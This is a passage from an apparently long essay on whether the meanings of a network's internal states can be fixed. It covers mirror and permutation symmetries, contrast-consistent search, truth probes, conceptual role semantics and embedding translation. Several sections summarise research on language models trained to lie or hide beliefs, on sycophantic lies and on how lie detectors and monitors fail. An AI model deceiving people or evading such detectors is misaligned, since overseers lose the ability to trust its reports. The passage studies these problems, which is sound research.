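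Under the flip, the robot avoids the obstacle and travels further than before. In the mirrored world, it hits the obstacle at the same point in the program and ends in column 5, the reflection of column 4.

This works for every program. Let π(*s*) be the mirror image of a state *s*, let *o* be an operation, and let *o*\* be its mirrored version, so that turning right becomes turning left and the other three operations apart from the two turns stay the same. Then

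π(run *o* on *s*) = run *o*\* on π(*s*)

We can check this one operation at a time. Turning right takes a robot from north to east, and turning left takes it from north to west, which is the mirror image of east. The other starting directions work the same way. Moving forward takes the mirrored robot to the mirrored square unless an obstacle blocks it, which happens exactly when one blocks the original robot. The marker operations change the same number of markers on the mirrored square. Since every step preserves the reflection, the whole program does too, and every training text describes the mirrored world as correctly as it describes the original.

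The probes can't distinguish the two readings either. Under the reassigned reading, "east" becomes "west", two columns to the right of the start becomes two columns to the left, and whether the robot faces an obstacle doesn't change. As with the colour probe in the toy network, we only have to swap the names of a probe's answers, so the linear probe still scores 63.2 and the one with two hidden layers still scores 82.3. No fixed swap worked for the flip, because the right swap depended on the robot's starting direction.

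Jin and Rinard's own framework leads to the same conclusion. Write acc(*A*, *B*) for a probe's score when the model learns from text generated under rules *A* and the probe has to predict states under rules *B*. If *M* is the original set of rules and *M*′ is an alternative, the effect of training the model on *M* instead of *M*′ is

acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*′, *M*)

If *M*′ is the mirrored world and its texts use the symbols in their mirrored senses, those texts are identical to the originals. The same training run then produces the same model, so the two scores are equal and the effect is zero. Jin and Rinard explicitly require an alternative that would have produced different text, so their method was not meant to exclude such a reading.

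The mirrored reading is a special case of the permutation theorem, but it is harder to dismiss as contrived because "left", "right", "east" and "west" are all ordinary meanings. We can rule it out by requiring that turnRight means turning right. But we could still rotate the whole grid by 90 degrees, so that "north" means east, "east" means south, and so on. A right turn is still a right turn on the rotated grid, so the rotation is an automorphism that keeps all five operations fixed. To rule it out too, we need to know that the first symbol of a printed grid stands for the top left corner. Jin and Rinard chose that convention when they printed their grids, and we can't learn it from the network.

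### Why random labels answer a different question

Researchers had a standard way to check their probes before these experiments. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, is reading them from the network or has learned the task itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual set of 45, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's score on the real tags minus its score on the random ones.

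| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Both probes identify parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with a hidden layer also memorises random tags very well, so its high score is weaker evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a way to tell whether a network's activity encodes a property. Pimentel and colleagues object that the original question is a false dichotomy, since a probe can learn a task from a representation only if the necessary information is there.

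Selectivity indicates how much a probe could achieve by memorising, but not which of two consistent sets of labels is right. Swapping "noun" and "verb" throughout the real tags would leave selectivity unchanged.

Random labels couldn't have tested the syntactic record hypothesis either. If Jin and Rinard had assigned random features to each state of the robot, a program's result would not have depended on how its operations combine. No probe could then have worked out the labels by interpreting a record of the program, so a low score would not have shown whether the model stored one. They needed labels that were wrong but still followed the rules of a programming language, and they called this method a semantic probing intervention.

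### Rotated and scrambled worlds

An earlier paper, *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022), compared orderly and random reassignments in language models trained only on text. It tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and four much smaller GPT-2 models. It examined only the models' answers, not their internal states.

In one task, the prompt contained 20 small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with the compass direction of the 1's position. The model then had to label a new grid. In a harder version, the examples covered only some directions, such as north, east and northeast, and the model had to name others, such as south and west. A similar task used colour names and the numerical codes computers use for them.

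Patel and Pavlick ran each task in three kinds of world. In the true world, the words had their usual meanings. In the rotated worlds, all the directions or colours shifted together, so the relations between them stayed the same. In the random world, the words referred to arbitrary positions or colours. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right.

| Task | True | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
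| Directions in new grids | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Directions missing from the examples | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Colours missing from the examples | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Guessing among the eight directions would score 0.13, and the GPT-2 models scored about that in both the true and rotated worlds. GPT-3 did much better when the words kept their relations to each other, and it made almost no difference whether "north" really meant north. These are old models, and their scores don't show what current ones can do.

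Patel and Pavlick compare this to being lost in the woods. If someone points east and tells you it is north, you will conclude that west is south. They used the rotated worlds to check that GPT-3 wasn't just repeating grids and labels it had memorised, and its scores suggest that it was using the relations between the words. But those relations fit the rotated worlds as well as the true one, so the labelled examples in the prompt had to determine which world it was in. One example wouldn't have been enough, because a grid labelled "north" doesn't show whether east is on the right or the left. A second example labelled "east" rules out the mirror image.

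*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used a similar idea to test whether models could give objects' coordinates when a map's axes were swapped, rotated or randomly permuted. It also evaluated only the models' answers.

### New meanings for familiar symbols

More recent experiments test whether a trained model can adopt new meanings given in the prompt. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such test, PLSemanticsBench. The model receives a program in a small version of the language C, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and has to predict the final values of the variables.

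In one condition, the rules swap the meanings of familiar symbols. For example, "+" means subtraction and "−" means addition, and "<" and ">" are also swapped. In another, unfamiliar letters from the Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual symbols, with the same meanings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eleven models on short programs written by people.

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
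|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The first two models had much more trouble with a familiar symbol in a new role than with a symbol they had hardly ever seen. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that most of the models relied on what the symbols meant in their training data. Most could match the formal rules to English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could evidently read the notation. But the notation still affected the results. QwQ got 71% right with exchanged meanings when the rules were written in a different formal style. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of these 2025 models, had almost no difficulty with short programs, but on very long, automatically generated ones its score fell from 69% to 39% when the meanings changed.

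PLSemanticsBench tests only behaviour. It resembles Jin and Rinard's flip more than the mirrored world, because the numbers keep their meanings when the operations change. No relabelling of the numbers would turn addition into subtraction, because 5 + 3 equals 3 + 5 but 5 − 3 doesn't equal 3 − 5. Swapping the two operations therefore changes the answers, so we can see from a model's answers whether it has followed the swap.

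*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) does something similar with English words in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It found that the effect of a new definition on the model's next-word predictions depended on the surrounding context. It measured only those predictions, and it cautions against using them to infer how the model represents the words internally.

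Two other studies did look inside the models. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) gave familiar words new positions in a network of connected points. The prompts listed the words in the order of a random walk along the connections. As the prompts got longer, the model's internal representations of the words suddenly rearranged to match the new network. When the words already had a strong order, as the days of the week do, the new arrangement appeared but didn't replace the old one. The researchers knew which word belonged at which point because they had designed the network.

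*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) followed this up by testing both internal states and behaviour. Even when their internal states reflected the new arrangement, open-weight models often struggled to use it, both to predict the next word and to reason about the new network. Reasoning models from the leading companies did somewhat better, but still imperfectly. Someone who looked only at the internal states might have concluded that the words had taken on new meanings for the model, although it could hardly use them that way.

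## Can logical relations show which internal states mean "true"?

Swapping "true" and "false" is the smallest exchange of meanings, and it may matter most for monitoring. A thought log of the kind Chalmers proposes would be worse than useless if it recorded each of a model's beliefs as its opposite. Logic seems like a good way to prevent this mistake. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and "A and B" is true only if A and B both are. If a model's internal states stand in these relations, perhaps we can work out which of them mean "true" without checking any facts.

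### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use logical relations to find which internal states mean "true". They designed their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), so that it doesn't need to be given correct answers, because people can't supply them for questions they find too hard, and a model that imitates people may repeat their mistakes.

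CCS starts from yes–no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". It turns each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", so one text is true and the other is false. It then records the model's internal state at the end of each text. The states differ partly because the texts end in different words, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state.

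A linear probe then gives each state a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is the number for "Yes" and *p*⁻ the number for "No", training looks for the probe with the smallest average value of

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Without it, the probe could give 0.5 to every text and still have zero loss. The probe's answer to a question is "yes" if the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is above 0.5.

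Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the questions. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for favouring one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. They suspected that the drop might have been caused by the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers in it.

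### One choice that the loss leaves open

Suppose that *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.1. If we replace every probability *p* with 1 − *p*, we get 0.1 and 0.9, and the probe now gives the opposite answer. The consistency loss doesn't change, because

((1 − *p*⁺) + (1 − *p*⁻) − 1)² = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)²

When *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ add up to 1, subtracting each from 1 swaps them. The swap doesn't change the smaller value, so the confidence loss stays the same. A linear probe can make this swap by reversing the sign of all its weights and its bias.

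If the probabilities don't add up to 1, replacing each with 1 minus itself can change the loss slightly. For example, going from 0.9 and 0 to 0.1 and 1 raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.02. The loss rises because its confidence term favours low probabilities, not because it detects truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, call this bias unmotivated and use a symmetrical version of the loss instead.

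Burns and colleagues knew that the loss doesn't determine which answer is "yes". For simplicity, they scored each probe both ways on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy. This uses the correct answers, but only to make a single choice between two options. It also means a CCS probe can never score below 50%.

*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) describes a similar symmetry in its unsupervised probes. It breaks the symmetry by first training the probes on the model's internal states for the answer words themselves. This requires no labelled questions, but a person must still choose which answer word to label 1.

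### Exchanging true and false turns "and" into "or"

Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could, in principle, show without labels which internal states mean "true". Suppose a probe sorts every statement into one of two groups, "high" or "low", and a compound of two statements is high only when both parts are.

| First part | Second part | Compound | If high means "true" | If high means "false" |
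|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | True, true: true | False, false: false |
| High | Low | Low | True, false: false | False, true: true |
| Low | High | Low | False, true: false | True, false: true |
| Low | Low | Low | False, false: false | True, true: true |

The fourth column is the truth table for "and", and the fifth is the truth table for "or". So if we know the compounds are conjunctions, high must mean "true". If we don't, we can swap "true" with "false" and "and" with "or", and everything still fits.

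Every logical connective has a partner of this kind, called its dual. If *f* is the original connective, the dual is

*f*\*(*A*, *B*) = not *f*(not *A*, not *B*)

The dual of "if A then B" is "B but not A", and the dual of "A or B but not both" is "both or neither". "Not" is its own dual, so contrast pairs can't show which internal state means "true". In the terms we used for fixed relations, swapping "true" and "false" is an automorphism of negation but not of conjunction.

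The same is true of degrees of belief. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, but if we replace each *p* with 1 − *p*, the compound can't be *less* probable than either part, which is the rule for "or". *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) extends the CCS loss from a statement and its negation to larger sets of related statements. A set that included conjunctions could rule out this swap, but only because the researchers would have specified which statements were conjunctions.

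Identifying "and" from the model's inferences, as Fodor tried to do for a human speaker, assumes that those inferences preserve truth. If high means "false", the same inferences from A and B to the compound and back preserve falsity instead, which is what we should expect if the compound means "A or B".

Only one city makes "The capital of Texas is …" true, while many make it false. This difference doesn't show which states mean "true" either, if "is the capital of" can be reinterpreted as "is not the capital of". In practice, we can easily choose the right reading because we know what "and" and "capital" mean in English, but we didn't learn that from the relations among the states.

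### Features that satisfy the same constraints

Even with the sign settled, the probe might have found something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any way of dividing the questions into two groups can achieve a perfect CCS loss. Let *h* be 1 for the questions in one group and 0 for the rest, and set

*p*⁺ = *h*, *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*

The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. With 20 questions, there are 2²⁰ such divisions, more than a million, and only two of them are the correct answers and their exact opposites. The theorem doesn't imply that a linear probe can find all of these divisions in a model's states, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

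In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, but many of its probes identified the added word perfectly.

In another experiment, a character called Alice gave wrong answers about companies, because she disliked capitalism, and right answers about everything else. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The researchers had set the sign using the other topics, so the choice of sign couldn't correct the answers about companies.

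Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on simple statements and their negations in LLaMA-30B. The loss was close to 0, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. In one layer, the probe's average output was 0.99 for statements without a negation and 0.01 for those with one. CCS subtracts each group's average activation to prevent this, so a better way of removing the difference between the groups might improve the results.

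Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that adding more logical constraints would solve the underlying problem, because truth isn't the only thing that obeys the laws of logic. In a possible world where Dallas is in California, "and" and "not" still work as they do here. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about other people's beliefs, which a language model probably represents because they help it predict what those people will write. If a person's beliefs are consistent, more logical constraints won't distinguish them from the model's own.

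### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal state is more like a belief the better it meets four criteria. Accuracy requires mostly true beliefs on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it. Coherence requires the beliefs to fit together logically and to stay the same when the wording changes. Uniformity requires one method of reading the states to work on every subject. Use requires the model to use the states to produce its output.

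The criteria differ in whether they rule out an exchange of true and false.

| Criterion | Rules out an exchange everywhere? | Rules out an exchange in one topic? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes, if we test that topic |
| Coherence | Only if we know what "and" means | Only if "and" must mean the same in every topic |
| Uniformity | No | Yes |
| Use | Only if we know what the model is trying to do | Only if we know what the model is trying to do |

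The second row shows how structure can help. If we swap true and false only for statements about cities, "and" has to mean "or" in those statements but keep its usual meaning everywhere else. We can reject this reading by requiring "and" to mean the same thing for every topic, even if we don't know what it means. One labeled statement is then enough to settle which states mean "true" across all topics.

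Accuracy is the main reason to reject an assignment that swaps "true" and "false" everywhere. Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with the Principle of Charity, which holds that we can interpret someone only if we assume that most of their beliefs are true. They also argue that true beliefs would help explain why language models perform so well. Neither of these reasons for preferring one assignment to another comes from the logical relations among the states.

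Even an accurate probe might be reversing what the model believes. In their 2023 paper, Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then reversing what he says. The forecasts are accurate, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes. We could discover this by seeing which stocks the uncle buys, provided he wants to make money.

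### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Most recent probes learn from labelled statements. The labels determine which sign means "true" in the training data, but the sign may not stay the same on other data. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes that classified about 82% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions of those statements.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found an even clearer reversal. They trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", labelled according to known facts. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random true statement than to a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every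 true one.

From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes may detect surface features instead of truth, such as whether the city and the country belong together. When they do, the ordinary sentence is true and the negated one is false.

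*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. But how models represent truth also depends on phrasing and difficulty. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on such five-city claims.

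Changing the topic lowers probes' scores less. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and did well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

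Ying and colleagues also told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In this setting, they swapped the labels for true and false statements, counting true ones as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, apparently because it had learned the swap.

A probe trained on all the data together worked well everywhere, so one direction separates honest from dishonest statements across these settings. But steering a smaller Llama model along a general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while steering along most topic-specific directions strengthened it. The general direction therefore does well on accuracy and uniformity, but there is little evidence that it meets the criterion of use.

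### Where the label "true" comes from

Researchers can use known facts to label statements about cities as true or false, but not to tell whether a model is lying, since a model that says something false may be mistaken. They therefore often use the model's own answers. In the test of sycophancy, Ying and colleagues assumed that the model believed the answer it gave without pressure from a user. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right.

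Recent coherence-based methods also use the model's answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) starts with labels from a pretrained model, then repeatedly retrains the model on some of the labels, relabels the rest and removes contradictions. The starting labels favour one of the two signs. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes the search for coherence as unsupervised but the whole training as semi-supervised.

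In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked for stronger evidence of belief. They trained 13 models to hide a belief and checked that it appeared in the models' written reasoning. One model assumed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie, starting from two ordinary ones. They tested two kinds of probe and a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers, and measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to lies and honest replies. The detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 when the ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had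 chosen models whose beliefs were visible there. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a way to detect that lie.

### Does assertion break the symmetry?

A natural reply is that if a model tends to assert a statement when its internal state is high and reject it when the state is low, a high state surely means "true". People mostly write what they think is true, and developers later train models to give correct answers.

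This is a good reply, but it assumes we know what counts as asserting something. Suppose that high means "false", that writing a sentence denies it, and that "Austin is the capital of Texas" means that Austin *isn't* the capital. Then when the model writes this sentence, it correctly denies a falsehood. As with the word "Dallas", we reject this reading because of how people use the language. English speakers use the sentence to assert that Austin is the capital.

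Training on text doesn't remove the need for this assumption. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a small model that learned to separate true statements from false ones because statements of the same kind appeared near each other, so separating them improved its predictions of what came next. This may explain why truth directions exist, but the pattern is the same if we swap "true" and "false". If true statements are more common in the training text, we can identify them by their frequency, but only because we already believe that people usually tell the truth.

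The reply also assumes that the model is sincere, which is what a lie detector is supposed to check. We can set the sign using ordinary questions and hope it stays the same when the model lies or plays a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes were unreliable, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given by the same character. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that a model can also deceive people without asserting anything false.

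Finally, a model that learns from human writing may assert what people commonly believe, even when it is false. Its assertions could then rule out a complete swap of true and false without showing whether a state means "true" or "widely believed".

How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues think a detector could still help with audits even if it picked up something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. But a safety argument might require 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal, and they conclude that current detectors can't support such claims.

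## Can the pattern of relations be enough for meaning?

A permuted assignment changes what a network's states stand for but not how they relate to one another, so we can't use the relations to determine which assignment is right. But some philosophers think a state's meaning is just its place among other states. If they are right, exchanging Texas and California changes no meanings, and a researcher who has worked out how the "Texas" features combine with others already knows what they mean.

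### Meaning as a role

Philosophers call this view conceptual role semantics. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) defended a version of it for human thought. A symbol's role is what it contributes to reasoning and decisions. Suppose someone's mind contains the sentence FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. On this view, the arrow means "if … then" because the sentence tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL when combined with FELIX IS A CAT, and FELIX IS NOT A CAT when combined with FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL.

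A symbol's role doesn't include all of its effects. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes their effects on human meals but not the amusement they may give penguins. In the encyclopedia entry *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997), Block adds that roles include the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances. Interpretability researchers measure effects of this kind when they intervene on a network.

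The view works well for words that we have to learn together. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" by using them to solve problems, and nobody can define one without relying on others in the group. Rapaport (2002) defends the purest form of the view in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, where the meaning of any expression is its role in the complete system of expressions. Permuting the referents doesn't change meaning in this sense.

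### Postage stamps and language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the view to language models. They reply to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus eavesdrops on two people and learns to use the word "coconut" correctly. If someone asked the octopus to find a coconut, it wouldn't know what to look for. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text can't learn meanings.

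Piantadosi and Hill object that this assumes meaning depends on reference. "Justice" has no object we can point to, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to objects than it seems. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps that sprout wings and fly the letter to its destination. We would still recognise them as stamps, because people pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. When credit cards were introduced, everyone knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

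If this is correct, we can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture or training data. A circuit like the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin would then be direct evidence about meaning. Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a model could learn roles from text. People's concepts shaped the text, so a model can infer the concepts from it, much as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

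They don't claim that models have everything people have, and they treat reference as "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's role. But they also claim that anyone with the right relationships between concepts can determine what a word refers to. The permutation theorem is a serious objection to this claim if all the relationships are inside the model, but it doesn't refute the view that roles are a kind of meaning. Researchers remain divided. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers thought that training only on text could give a model a nontrivial understanding of language.

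### Language without reference

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy defend a more radical position called internalism. They argue that people, rather than words, refer to things, and that a word is more like an instruction to the brain systems we use for thinking and planning. Someone who says "The previous emperor of Kansas is about to announce their new mixtape" connects the words to a model of the world in their own head, whether or not the words correspond to anything outside it.

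Baggio and Murphy deny that this supports finding meaning in a network's internal structure. They think language models lack the cognitive systems that an internalist account needs and can't form intentions to communicate. On their view, a network could have the right relations among its states without those states meaning anything. They still want us to be able to judge whether a model's output is true, so they suggest treating "electron" in an AI-written summary as referring to electrons.

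Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, are more favourable to language models. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism, in which an expression gets its meaning from the inferences that a community's norms allow. They argue that language models produce meaningful text without representing an external world, and they propose that truth for such a model is a matter of consensus, which developers help create by training the model on human ratings. But norms and consensus belong to a community, so we can't find them by examining the network alone. A consensus can also be wrong about the facts. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, points out that even inferentialism requires some interaction with the world.

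### Which relations belong to the role?

Piantadosi and Hill give the example of a symbol AND, which means conjunction only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. But the logical pattern stays the same if we swap "true" with "false" and "and" with "or". If meaning were only a position in this pattern, AND in one network could mean the same as OR in another. To prevent this, a symbol's role has to include something more, such as a tendency to assert what is true.

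Block noticed a similar problem with "cat" and "dog". If we count only inferences that hold by definition, such as "If it's a cat, it's an animal", the two words have the same role. We can tell them apart in one person's mind because they are different symbols, and being a cat rules out being a dog. But we still can't tell which of another person's two symbols corresponds to our "cat".

We could add that cats purr and dogs bark, but it is hard to know where to stop. Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't. If every inference contributes to meaning, they mean different things by "tiger", and hardly any two people have a concept in common. The same would be true of two networks trained separately. Block proposes replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. This helps only if concepts play fairly similar roles in different systems, which researchers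 can test.

### The shape of colour space

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) ran an early test with colour words. They used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. For each of 18 common colour words, they found the average position of the samples with that name in CIELAB, a space in which distances match the differences people see. They then took the vectors for the same words from three language models trained only on text and checked whether words close together in one space were also close in the other.

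The two spaces were modestly similar. When the vectors came from ordinary sentences, the best layer of BERT had a rank correlation of 0.26 with colour space, where 1 would mean that both spaces ranked all pairs of colours by similarity in the same order. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours at random, the correlation was no longer significant.

They already knew which vector was for "red" and where red was in colour space, so they measured how well a known pairing fitted. Finding the pairing would be much harder. There are about 6.4 quadrillion ways to pair 18 words with 18 colours, and with a correlation this low, some wrong pairings might well fit better than the right one.

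### Søgaard's argument from translation

Anders Søgaard, who worked on the colour study, argues that structural resemblance can give a language model a form of reference. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, compares five positions:

- Models have no semantics at all.
- They have only inferential semantics, which concerns relations between expressions.
- They also refer to things, because their internal structure resembles the world's.
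- They also refer to things, but because their words belong to chains of communication that lead back to those things.
- Only chatbots that learn from human feedback refer to things.

Søgaard defends a sixth position, that both resemblance and communication contribute to reference. Resemblance might matter more for colour words, and communication for people's names.

Researchers can use models to build a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. The main argument for resemblance is that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations between expressions, so they must have learned more.

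The first premise is doubtful, because we could still match two systems that contain only relations between expressions if those relations are alike. English and French speakers talk about much the same world, so we should expect their words to have similar relations, and someone who thinks that models have only inferential semantics can accept this. Søgaard distinguishes weak reference, which is to some representation of the world, from strong reference, which is to the world itself, and claims only that there is evidence for the weak kind. If weak reference requires only a good match, the disagreement is partly about what "reference" means.

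Søgaard also replies to Newman, who showed that we can always invent a relation that gives a collection the structure we want. In a language model, the relation is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, so we aren't free to invent one. This is a good reply for the model, but we also have to choose a relation between the things outside it, as Abdou and colleagues did with perceived differences between colours. Once both relations are fixed, a close match is a real discovery, though the researchers still supply the assumption that closeness in the model stands for closeness in colour.

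### Translating between spaces without a dictionary

Text embedding models now provide much stronger evidence that separately trained models have similar structures. These models turn a passage of text into a vector so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. Two such models generally use unrelated coordinates, so a vector from one is useless in the other.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a translator that learns to convert one model's vectors into another's without any matching pairs. Each embedding model received a million passages that the other never did. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network classifies as real. The translator must also recover the original vector after translating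 it into the other model's space and back, and preserve the similarities between vectors.

To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated the vectors for new passages and ranked 8,192 candidate vectors by closeness to each translation. A random order would put the correct vector in about 4,096th place on average.

| Translation | Similarity to the correct vector | Correct vector ranked first | Average rank |
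|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| GTE to GTR | 0.75 | 91% | 2.64 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 2.56 |
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 1.00 |

The last row is the least impressive, despite its perfect ranking. Stella and GTE are both based on BERT, and Stella's vectors ranked the correct candidate first every time even without translation. The models in the other rows have different base models, and their untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

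The translations preserved enough meaning to be a security risk. Jha and colleagues used an existing method to turn translated vectors back into text and recovered some information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails. Someone who steals a database of vectors could therefore learn what the documents are about without access to the model that produced them, much as a codebreaker can work from only the patterns in a code and a language they already understand.

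The method was less successful on medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages. For models with different foundations, the correct record ranked first between 1% and 60% of the time. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) reports averages instead, because identifying the best run requires some known pairs. It gives the correct match's average rank as a fraction of the number of candidates, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. vec2vec scored 0.41.

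A simpler method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), solves the stability problem with a linear map that is close to a rotation. It needed only 60,000 sentences and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and it ranked the correct vector first 96% to 100% of the time. Schnaus and colleagues measured its average score as 0.0003. Unlike the contrived alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues, a rotation can't work as a lookup table, so the resemblance must be in the spaces themselves.

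### Why irregular geometry makes matching possible

Dar's method first sorts the vectors in each space into 20 clusters of similar passages and measures the similarity between every pair of clusters. It then looks for the pairing π of clusters in space *A* with clusters in space *B* that gives the highest value of

the sum of *S*_A(*i*, *j*) × *S*_B(π(*i*), π(*j*)) over all pairs of clusters *i* and *j*

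where *S*_A and *S*_B are the similarities in the two spaces. The method never compares a cluster in one space directly with a cluster in the other.

Suppose, for example, that we know the three clusters in space *A* are about medicine, diet and football, but we have only the labels X, Y and Z for the three in space *B*.

| Space *A* | Similarity | Space *B* | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and diet | 0.8 | Y and Z | 0.8 |
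| Diet and football | 0.5 | X and Y | 0.5 |
| Medicine and football | 0.1 | X and Z | 0.1 |

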